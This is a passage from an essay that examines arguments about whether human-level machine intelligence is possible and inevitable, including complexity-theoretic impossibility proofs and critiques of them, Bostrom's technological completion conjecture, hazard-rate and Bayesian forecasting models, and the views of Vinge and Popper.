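The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a blind guess would do so, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a guess succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. With a margin of 1/*n*² and an *n* of 100, the program has to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as it has a non-negligible chance of finding one.

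Computer scientists call a method tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. At a billion steps a second, when *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no tractable method solves Dr Ingenia's problem, even with so low a bar. The result depends on a conjecture that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

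To prove this, van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast solution to Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples that pair a string of *n* digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. She also has a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. She has to find out which. The proof then runs as follows:

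1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method that works on data from any distribution.
2. Give her the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and call each string a "situation" and each single digit a "behaviour".
3. Her method produces a program. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect short program exists, her method will almost certainly have produced at least one program that clearly beats a coin toss. If no short program can beat a coin toss, her method cannot have produced one that does.
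5. The score of the best program therefore reveals which half of the promise is true, and it does so quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no quick solution, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a tractable way to do it, and they think they have proved that none exists.

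### The hardest case and the human case

The proof about Dr Ingenia shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that no fast method can learn from. Similarly, if a locksmith claims that she can open any lock within an hour, one lock that nobody can open that quickly proves her wrong, but she may still be able to open your front door in that time.

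In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) traces the error to a change in what D means. In the main text of van Rooij and colleagues' paper, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. If D is human behaviour, the second step fails, because the data from Perfect-vs-Chance are not human behaviour and Dr Ingenia's method may not work on them. If D can be any such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that some easily computed rules are impossible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

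A secret code is one such rule. A computer with the key can produce millions of messages paired with their coded versions, but someone without the key can study them for years and still not be able to encode a new message. Human behaviour has far more structure than this. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and people rarely utter random strings of letters.

To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct label for a photograph", every step of the proof stays the same, so no machine should be able to learn to label the photographs. But in 2012 a neural network learned to do it well. The same reasoning would show that a machine cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, a trivial task.

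Van Rooij and colleagues offer a worst-case result, meaning that it concerns the hardest distribution a method might face. A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most others. For example, checking whether a long list of conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, but easy if each condition involves only two statements. Computer scientists use the name Heuristica for a hypothetical world in which a large family of problems is hard in the worst case but easy on average. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) study how to learn distributions in that world. Nobody knows whether we live in it. Even proving that learning is hard on average would not be enough for van Rooij and colleagues, because human behaviour is a single distribution and may be much easier or harder to learn than the average.

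The result also concerns how quickly the work grows as situations become more complicated. It does not establish how large *n* must be before the work becomes unmanageable. Human lives and the situations people meet in them are finite, so a method that eventually requires too much work might still be practical for every situation a human faces.

One defence is that the proof does restrict D, because a computer must be able to produce the examples quickly, as a human brain presumably could. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little. A computer can quickly produce gibberish or encoded messages, but that does not make either typical of human behaviour.

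Another possible defence is that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encoding messages, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow every procedure, and points out that they usually write down the intermediate steps, which may make learning much easier if the data include them. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, a machine may well be unable to predict the coded message. But a person without the key could not predict it either, so this failure would not put the machine below human level.

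To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and show that it is hard to learn, even with built-in assumptions that suit the task. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for instance, had a design suited to pictures, which made the search much easier than a blind one. Children learn to behave like humans within about twenty years, from far less data than Dr Ingenia has, presumably because evolution has given them brains suited to the task. No one has proved that engineers can't find an equally good design for a machine, although they may never find one.

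Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's, because they gave her generous conditions. Perfect data and a low standard for success do make her task easier. But the proof also requires her method to work on every distribution, which no real engineer needs, and this makes her task harder. The real task could therefore be easier than hers. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

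### What the arguments would rule out

Even if both arguments were sound, they would not rule out the same machines.

| Kind of machine | Landgrebe and Smith | Van Rooij and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A computer that learns only from examples of human behaviour | Impossible | Impossible in any practical time |
| A computer that also learns by trial and error | Impossible | Not ruled out |
| A computer that emulates a scanned brain | Impossible | Not ruled out |
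| An engineered machine that is not a digital computer | Impossible, they claim | Not ruled out |

Landgrebe and Smith extend their conclusion to every engineered machine, because they think engineers need a mathematical model of whatever they design. But the four premises concern software, so they don't exclude the kind of non-digital machine that Penrose's view allows.

Van Rooij and colleagues present their conclusion as covering every method, but in their proof Dr Ingenia has only examples of behaviour to work from. Someone who emulates a brain can also examine the brain. A program that learns chess by playing against itself learns which moves win, and may end up better than any human without playing like one. A machine could likewise do human-level work without doing it the way humans do.

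The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against parts of both arguments. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. After a few exchanges, there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe. Yet language models routinely give sensible replies in conversations that nobody has had. They don't need an example of every conversation, just as a child can learn to add without seeing every sum.

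Landgrebe and Smith respond that these systems understand nothing and can deal only with matters their training covered. The point about understanding is Searle's and doesn't affect what a machine can do, but an inability to handle new matters would. Nobody emulated a brain to build the systems that now reportedly finish week-long tasks. This counts against the first premise, at least for a large part of human work. It doesn't refute the conclusion, because these systems still do worse at work whose results can't be checked automatically. Landgrebe and Smith would expect such failures, but so would anyone who thinks the technology is unfinished.

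The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns all distributions, so no AI system could refute it. Evidence can only count for or against their further claim that human behaviour is too hard to learn. By their definition, a machine only has to do slightly better than blind guessing, and a blind guess at a reply in English would be a random string of letters. A language model that gave a human-like reply one time in ten would do enormously better than that, and current models do far better still. So written human behaviour, at least, does not seem to be one of the unlearnable distributions.

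Van Rooij and colleagues answer that such systems look human-like only in undemanding tests and are wrong in exponentially many situations. Asking for demanding tests is fair, but a system can make a huge number of errors and still have a low error rate. If *n* is 100, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so a system that was wrong in 1 per cent of them would be wrong in about 10²⁸.

They also predict that performance cannot keep up as situations become more complex. AI systems can finish steadily longer tasks, which is some evidence against this, although Naam disputes the measurements and a task's length is only a rough guide to its complexity. If this growth stopped, their prediction would be more plausible, but we would still have to rule out more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of money, chips or training data.

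## From possible to eventual

Even if human-level machine intelligence is possible, it may be one of the many possible things that nobody ever makes. People could build a brick pyramid twice as tall as the Great Pyramid of Giza, but they probably never will, because it would cost a fortune and have no use. Anyone who claims that human-level machine intelligence is inevitable needs a reason to think it is different from the pyramid.

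Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible" does not show that a possible technology will eventually be built. He made it in the summer of 2019, a few days after Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI, according to a profile by Cade Metz that the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted. Taken literally, the remark is false, since the pyramid is also possible and has not been built. Microsoft's desire for the technology and its ability to pay for it explain more than the fact that the technology is possible.

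Garrison Lovely, a journalist, replies in his newsletter Obsolete that technology is the product of "deliberate human choices" and that no technology is inevitable. He is right that somebody has to choose to build a technology, but that choice can still be easy to predict. To argue from "possible" to "eventual", we need to know how people are likely to choose over a very long time, and whether they will have that time.

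### Whatever physics does not forbid

The physicist David Deutsch divides all physical transformations into those that the laws of nature forbid and those that are "achievable given the right knowledge". The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes his examples. The laws of nature forbid communication faster than light. Stars form out of hydrogen without any help, but air and water turn into a tree only where the necessary knowledge is present in the tree's genes.

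Deutsch argues that any transformation the laws of nature allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. Suppose a transformation broke no law of nature, but no technology could ever achieve it, however much people knew. This would itself be a regularity in nature, and Deutsch holds that every such regularity has an explanation. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws would forbid the transformation after all.

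In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch applies this to a simple fusion reactor, which is beyond present technology. Physicists are confident that no law of physics forbids one, so he concludes that people lack only the knowledge of how to build it. He takes the same view of AGI in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. Like Chalmers, he argues that a computer can emulate any physical object to any level of detail. He concludes that AGI must be possible, even though he thinks the field made no progress in its first six decades.

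But "achievable given the right knowledge" doesn't mean that anyone will acquire the knowledge, or use it. Deutsch's own *Constructor Theory* (2012) proposes that fundamental theories should describe which transformations can be caused to happen and which cannot, whereas physicists usually try to predict what will happen. We could learn from such a theory that a fusion reactor is possible, but not that there will be one.

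He also applies the division to transformations that are limited to a given amount of time and resources. It may be possible to build a human-level machine, but impossible to build one by 2040 with the chips and electricity available. The division therefore doesn't support any particular date.

Deutsch goes further than calling AGI "achievable". *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, lists among his points that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent. To call it inevitable, he also needs the premise that people will keep creating knowledge until they find what AGI requires.

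### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture. It states that unless scientific and technological development "effectively" ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

In Bostrom's view, funding decisions affect which capabilities arrive first, but not which ones people eventually get. Suppose governments moved their funding for machine intelligence research to medicine. Brain scanners and computer chips would still improve, because doctors and many others want them. After a century or two, machine intelligence might be so easy to build that a small team could do it, or people might get the same capability indirectly.

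The conjecture isn't true by definition, and Bostrom describes two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never manage it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. The giant pyramid fits this second case, but it isn't an important capability.

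Bostrom doubts that difficulty alone would often stop people from ever developing a technology. If a technology needs many steps and people can manage each one, they should expect a long wait rather than permanent failure. He asks those who doubt that technology will transform human life whether they mean "never" or only "not soon", and whether they think it still won't have happened in 200 years, or in 10,000.

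Permanent failure is more plausible for a technology that people can't divide into manageable steps. Bostrom's example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody can develop by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. The AI systems of 2026 don't seem to be like this. Engineers train them by repeatedly correcting their errors, and a partly successful system is useful enough to sell, which helps pay for the next one. But the remaining steps to human-level intelligence might not be as manageable.

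The conjecture also concerns capabilities, not particular machines, and people can already get human-level intellectual work done by hiring humans. So the conjecture supports human-level machine intelligence most strongly if a machine could be cheaper, faster or more reliable than a person. The example of the brain does not show whether that is possible.

### What could stop it for good

Bostrom's conjecture holds only if development continues, and Chalmers similarly qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be motivational, when people don't want the machine enough to build it, or situational, when people want it but circumstances such as a nuclear war prevent them. He doesn't think anything within AI research can exclude such events,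 so we have to estimate their probability on other grounds.

Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it prevents people from using a capacity they have to build the machine. If he counted anything that prevents the machine from being built, his conclusion would be trivially true. Under his definition, it could be false. If people spent the next thousand years trying to build the machine, in peace and with plenty of money, and failed because they never understood how, no defeater would have occurred and his conclusion would be false. He admits that some cases are unclear. If the machine needed more electricity than the world could supply, one might say either that circumstances had prevented people from using their capacity or that they had never had it.

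Chalmers's conclusion covers the next few centuries, so a long delay is enough to stop the machine from being built in that period. A claim about "some day" has no time limit, and only a permanent obstacle matters. If a war set technology back by 500 years, people could still build the machine afterwards.

Bostrom thinks few obstacles short of extinction would be permanent. Past collapses affected particular societies while others carried on, and he finds it hard to think of a worldwide collapse that people would survive but never recover from. Civilisation could collapse and recover indefinitely only if the cause were always strong enough to bring down every civilisation, never strong enough to kill everyone, and impossible to avoid. He expects such a cycle would eventually end, either in extinction or in a civilisation that lasted.

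A lack of interest or a ban would likewise have to last forever and apply everywhere. In a shorter chapter with the same title and date, Bostrom observes that when one country stopped developing in the past, others continued, and could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A single world government would have no rivals to do this.

### Adding up the chances

Even if people keep trying to build the machine and have some chance of success each year, they won't necessarily succeed eventually, because the chance may shrink too fast.

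To see why, we need the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Let h(*t*) be the hazard rate at time *t*. In a very short interval d*t*, the chance that nobody builds the machine is 1 − h(*t*)d*t*. Multiplying these chances together for all the intervals up to time *T* gives the chance that nobody has built it by then. As the intervals get shorter, the product approaches exp(−∫h), so

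P(someone builds it by time *T*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(*t*) d*t*).

The integral is the total hazard over the period. For example, a hazard of 2 per cent a year for 50 years adds up to 1, and the chance that someone builds the machine in that time is 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent.

To find the chance that anyone *ever* builds human-level machine intelligence, we add up the hazard over the whole future. The chance is 1 only if that total is infinite. Any constant hazard above zero has an infinite total, so even at one in a million a year, the machine is certain to arrive, after an average wait of a million years.

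The hazard could fall, however, because researchers try their most promising ideas first or gradually lose interest. Suppose it is *a*/(1 + *t*)² per decade, where *t* is the number of decades from now. This adds up to *a* over the whole future, so the chance of eventual success is 1 − exp(−*a*). If *a* is 1, that chance is 63 per cent, the same as for 50 years at 2 per cent. The hazard then starts at about 10 per cent a year, falls to 2.5 per cent after ten years, and is below 0.1 per cent after a century. Success remains possible in every year, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it never happens.

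If the hazard is *a*/(1 + *t*), which falls more slowly, the total hazard over all time is infinite and success is eventually certain, but it may take too long to matter in practice. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *t* is again in decades, so that the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year. The chance of success then takes about 10,000 years to reach 50 per cent and about 100 billion years to reach 90 per cent.

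### A race between two events

These calculations assume that people can go on trying forever. But something may end technological development before the predicted technology is invented. Statisticians call two such possibilities competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents the other.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. If it is possible and has not yet been built, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone builds it and a 0.2 per cent chance that development ends for good. The machine is then ten times as likely to arrive in any year as development is to end, so it comes first in ten cases out of eleven, or about 91 per cent. Allowing for the 5 per cent chance of impossibility reduces this to about 86 per cent.

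To find the chance by a given time, let *h* be the hazard of arrival and *k* the hazard that development ends. The chance that someone builds the machine within *T* years is

0.95 × *h*/(*h* + *k*) × (1 − exp(−(*h* + *k*)*T*)).

Over 25 years this is 0.95 × 0.909 × 0.423, or about 37 per cent. The following table also gives results for a lower hazard of arrival.

| Hazard of arrival | Within 25 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
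|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 37% | 77% | 86% |
| 1% a year | 21% | 55% | 79% |
| 0.5% a year | 11% | 34% | 68% |

Halving the hazard from 2 to 1 per cent nearly halves the chance of arrival within 25 years, but lowers the chance of eventual arrival by only seven points. Two people could therefore disagree widely about dates and still agree that the machine will probably arrive. A person can also be much more confident that it will arrive than about when.

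By contrast, the yearly chance that development ends affects the chance of eventual arrival more than the chance of arrival within 25 years. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put its chance of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, Leslie's risk is about 0.07 per cent a year and Rees's is at least 0.7 per cent. If the yearly chance of arrival is 2 per cent, the chance of eventual arrival would be 92 per cent with Leslie's figure and at most 71 per cent with Rees's. The chance within 25 years would hardly change, at 37 and 35 per cent.

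These estimates may overstate the chance that extinction will prevent human-level machine intelligence. Bostrom suggests that scholars who think the danger of extinction is severe may be more likely to write books about it. He also counts superintelligent machines among the possible causes, but an extinction they caused would not have prevented human-level machines from being built.

We can safely forecast eventual arrival only if the hazard of arrival is well above the chance that development ends. Suppose the machine is so hard to build that the hazard is only 0.05 per cent a year, while the chance that development ends is 0.2 per cent a year. Development is then four times as likely to end first, and the chance that anyone ever builds the machine falls to 19 per cent. We therefore need to estimate the hazard, which nobody can observe directly.

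### What seventy years of failure show

Historians usually date the field of AI to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. By 2026, then, researchers had tried for 70 years without building a human-level machine, which is one piece of evidence about the hazard. Chalmers thinks the field's repeated disappointments should change our earlier beliefs significantly, but he finds it unclear what lesson to draw.

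The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for cases like this. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance, *p*, of rising each day, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). Under these assumptions, after *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

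If each year of AI research is a trial, there have been no successes in 70 trials, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. The chance of failing in that year and in the 24 after it is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 95/96, which simplifies to 71/96, or 74 per cent. The chance of success within 25 years is therefore 26 per cent.

Laplace's rule also makes eventual success certain. Before any trials, the chance of failing *n* times in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows. This certainty comes from the uniform prior, which assigns zero probability to *p* being exactly zero and so rules out impossibility before anyone has looked at the evidence. The same reasoning would prove that somebody will eventually build a perpetual-motion machine, however many inventors have failed.

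To avoid this, we can set aside some probability for "impossible". Suppose a person gives it 10 per cent in 1956 and keeps a uniform prior for the other 90. If the machine is impossible, 70 failures are certain. If it is possible, the uniform prior gives 70 failures in a row a chance of only 1/71. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the machine is impossible is now

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/71) = 89 per cent.

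Nearly all the force of this argument that machines will never match people comes from the uniform prior, under which a possible machine had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year. Seventy years of failure should astonish someone who expected that, but few people would expect it of a project this ambitious.

Another person might start with a Beta(1, 300) prior, which makes low values of *p* much more likely than high ones and gives an initial chance of success of about 1 in 300 a year. If the machine is possible, she gives 70 failures in a row a chance of 300/370, or 81 per cent. After those failures, her probability that the machine is impossible rises only from 10 to 12 per cent.

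| | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 300) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year, if possible | 50% | 0.3% |
| Chance of success within 70 years, if possible | 99% | 19% |
| Chance that it is impossible, after 70 failures | 89% | 12% |
| Chance of success within the next 25 years | 3% | 6% |

Both people started with the same 10 per cent and saw the same 70 failures. The one who was more optimistic in 1956 is now more pessimistic about both the next 25 years and the whole future. Before we can use the failures to judge whether the machine is possible, we have to decide how soon we would have expected it to arrive if it were.

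### How to choose the prior

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tries to use history to make that decision. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if she had been isolated since 1956 and had learned only how much effort people were putting into AI and that they had not yet succeeded. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

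Davidson rejects the uniform prior partly because it makes success 91 per cent likely within the first ten years. It also gives different answers for trivial reasons. If each trial lasts two years, the figure for the first ten years is 83 per cent, and if each lasts a month, it is 99 per cent. He replaces Laplace's rule with a family of rules that have four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial.
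- The number of "virtual successes" determines how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start date determines when the failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial might be a year, an amount of research or an increase in computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Suppose the chance starts at 1/100 and 50 years of research fail. With 0.1 virtual successes, it drops to 1/600. Davidson thinks this is an overreaction, because 50 failures are not very surprising when each attempt had a 1 per cent chance. With ten virtual successes, it drops only to 1/105, which he thinks is too little. He prefers a value between 0.5 and 1. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, his prior is Beta(1, 299), almost the same as the one above.

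The start date matters less than one might expect. People have tried to save themselves work since ancient times, so someone might start counting in 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 0.22 per cent. But a year in ancient Egypt produced far less new technology than a year does now. When Davidson weights each year by its economic growth, the chance rises to 2.7 per cent.

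The first-trial probability makes the most difference. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are sets of cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 | Most informative |
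| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the ambitious technologies, he lists 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list includes only successes, it makes such projects look easier than they are, and his estimate of 1/300 is meant to correct for that. The transformative technologies give an upper limit because history contains so few of them, perhaps two. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may be nothing like building a mind.

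Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 a year gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. If a trial is instead a certain percentage increase in total research effort, the central estimate is 8 per cent, and if it is an increase in the computing power of the largest systems, the estimate is 15 per cent. These estimates are higher because research effort and computing power were both growing fast, so a few years would include many trials. Davidson combines the versions and gives a starting weight of 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. His central estimates are then 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. His low estimates, which give impossibility a starting weight of 20 per cent, are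 1 per cent by 2036 and 5 per cent by 2100. His high estimates for the same dates are 18 and 35 per cent.

He also concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against it arriving soon. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5 per cent must have believed, before the research started, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The model treats AI research as a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the article called the method "useless" and objected that a "first trial" of AGI makes no sense, let alone one with a sensible probability. Indeed, nobody in 1956 made a single attempt that might have produced AGI by the end of the year.

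Davidson replies that the trials don't have to be real. The model amounts to a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that AGI has an even chance of arriving within 299 years of the start. A reader can judge whether that is reasonable without believing in yearly attempts. This answers the objection about trials, but the first-trial probability still depends on reference classes that may not resemble AGI very closely.

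### What the count leaves out

Counting failures treats every year without AGI the same, whether researchers were nearly finished or had hardly begun. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are, and says some people will consider it the most important evidence.

Suppose, for example, that the machine requires ten discoveries in a fixed order, and that in any year researchers have a 10 per cent chance of making the next one. After 70 years without a machine, the count is 70 failures and no successes, however many discoveries remain. If only one remains, they have a 93 per cent chance of finishing within another 25 years. If five remain, the chance is 10 per cent, and if all ten remain, it is less than one in 10,000.

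Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in order. These made success much less likely in the early years than his main model did, but after a few decades the yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two. They converged because he assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained, so there might be only one. The count of failures so far is a reasonable guide for someone without that knowledge, but someone who can see how the work is going has better evidence.

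In 2021 Davidson thought that this evidence would make AGI less likely in the near term than his model suggested, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. AI systems can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week, which points the other way. Suppose such progress is ten times as likely if human-level machine intelligence is possible as if it is impossible. Someone who started with the uniform prior would then lower her probability for "impossible" from 89 to 44 per cent, and someone who started with Beta(1, 300) would lower it from 12 to about 1 per cent.

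The factor of ten is open to dispute. In the summary of his talk, Deutsch says that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI", and even that an AI program is the opposite of an AGI. If he is right, we can't tell from better AI systems how many steps remain, and the count of failures is as informative as before. He can call AGI inevitable while seeing no sign of it because he relies on an argument from physics, which neither the failures nor the progress affects.

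His objection is stronger if AGI means a machine that thinks as people do, which he says would be a person. It is weaker if AGI is defined by the work a machine can do, because a system that does more of that work than its predecessor is closer to the goal. The goal may still take a long time to reach, because the remaining work could be much harder than what machines already do.

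## Predicting an invention without knowing how it will be made

Deutsch is confident that people can build AGI, even though he thinks six decades of research brought them no closer to it. Vernor Vinge was similarly confident in 1983 that people would soon create superhuman intelligences. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he wrote that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity" and that the world would pass beyond human understanding. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Vinge was surer of this outcome than of the process leading to it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

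It can be reasonable to predict that a problem will be solved without knowing how. If a woman finishes the crossword every morning, her husband can be confident that she will finish today's, even if he couldn't fill in a single answer himself. He knows that the puzzle has a solution and that she has solved hundreds like it. The brain is evidence that some solution exists to the problem of building human-level machine intelligence. But nobody has solved hundreds of similar problems, so anyone who predicts success needs another reason to expect it.

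### Vinge's reasons and doubts

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave his reasons in *Technological Singularity*. Computers had been improving at a steady rate for decades, and greater-than-human intelligence might come about in several ways. He also thought that people were too competitive not to pursue it, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world is terrified of it.

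That conclusion depends heavily on the word "can". Competition gives people a reason to try to build something, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. A company that found a cure for the common cold would make a fortune, but none has found one.

Vinge acknowledged that the attempt might fail. He cited Penrose's and Searle's arguments and the possibility that a single neuron does far more computing than most people think. If any of these objections was right, he wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". He later called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), though he still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic future.

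In another talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how the failure might come about. In his scenario, people never work out how to "do the software". Ambitious projects to use ever more powerful computers fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers then stop paying for faster computers that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, ends even though chips have not reached any obvious physical limit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

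He sketched three futures that might follow. In one, the great powers return to threatening each other with nuclear weapons. In another, a golden age, a smaller population lives well for thousands of years. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this much more plausible than the golden age, but still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

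Vinge's talk described what failure would look like, so we can check it in a way we can't check a prediction of "some day". If he was right, we should by now be seeing larger software projects fail in larger ways. Instead, AI systems have become steadily more useful as companies have given them more computing power. The software could still stall before it reaches human level, but it would do so later than he described.

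### Popper and the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries at all. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his argument, from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational methods, how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.

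Popper supports the second step by pointing out that if we knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow, we would already have the discovery, and they could not make it tomorrow. He was arguing against thinkers such as Marx, who claimed to have found the laws by which societies develop. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, uses Thomas Malthus as an example of the problem. Malthus predicted that a growing population would run out of food, but he could not have known how much people would later learn about farming and birth control.

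The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes the same point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is, so the man describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. He then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

The argument in the story holds because the man predicts a design. If he had predicted only that two people would some day be able to move a stone that now takes ten, he would not have had to invent anything, and he would have been right whether somebody came up with the wheel, put logs under the stone or tamed an ox. Mises Wire gives the real example of television, which some people predicted at the beginning of the twentieth century although they had no idea how to make a set.

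Human-level machine intelligence is like the stone in that the term describes what a machine would do and leaves its design open, so someone can predict the machine without having invented it. Popper's argument does show that we cannot describe in detail how an undiscovered method will work, but this does not count against Vinge, who said that he could not do so.

Mises Wire also objects more directly that Popper counts something as future knowledge only if we don't have it now, so it is true by definition that we have none of it. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in the exam, because they can't know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Experience makes it a very good guess that people will make discoveries nobody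 now expects, but logic alone does not prove it.

McDonough notes that Popper still allowed for some predictions, such as an economist's prediction that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". Chalmers's forecast of AI "absent defeaters" is also conditional, but it spans centuries, while McDonough thinks economists can be trusted only over a few years.

Popper's argument counts against certainty. Malthus was wrong because of discoveries he could not have foreseen, and such discoveries could also upset a prediction of machine intelligence. Somebody may discover that neurons do far more than anyone suspected, or find a cheaper way to get the work done. People may also react to the prediction. McDonough points out that capitalists could learn from Marx what was supposed to destroy them and change their ways. A government that believed Vinge could try to prevent what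 he predicted, while a company might hurry to achieve it first, as Fisher and Severini observe.

We can know that a problem will probably be solved without having the solution, but only if we have some evidence that people are able to solve it. People who predict an invention without knowing how to make it usually rely on a trend, the number of possible routes to it, or trial and error.

### Following a trend

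In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years because computer hardware had improved steadily. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now a little over four years away.

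To get a date from a trend, we also need to know how far the trend has to go. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. Others suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of 10¹⁰. If computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, they close the smaller gap in 20 years and the larger one in 67. The trend therefore gives 2012 or 2059, depending on how much computing neurons do. Most participants agreed with Moravec, who expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years.

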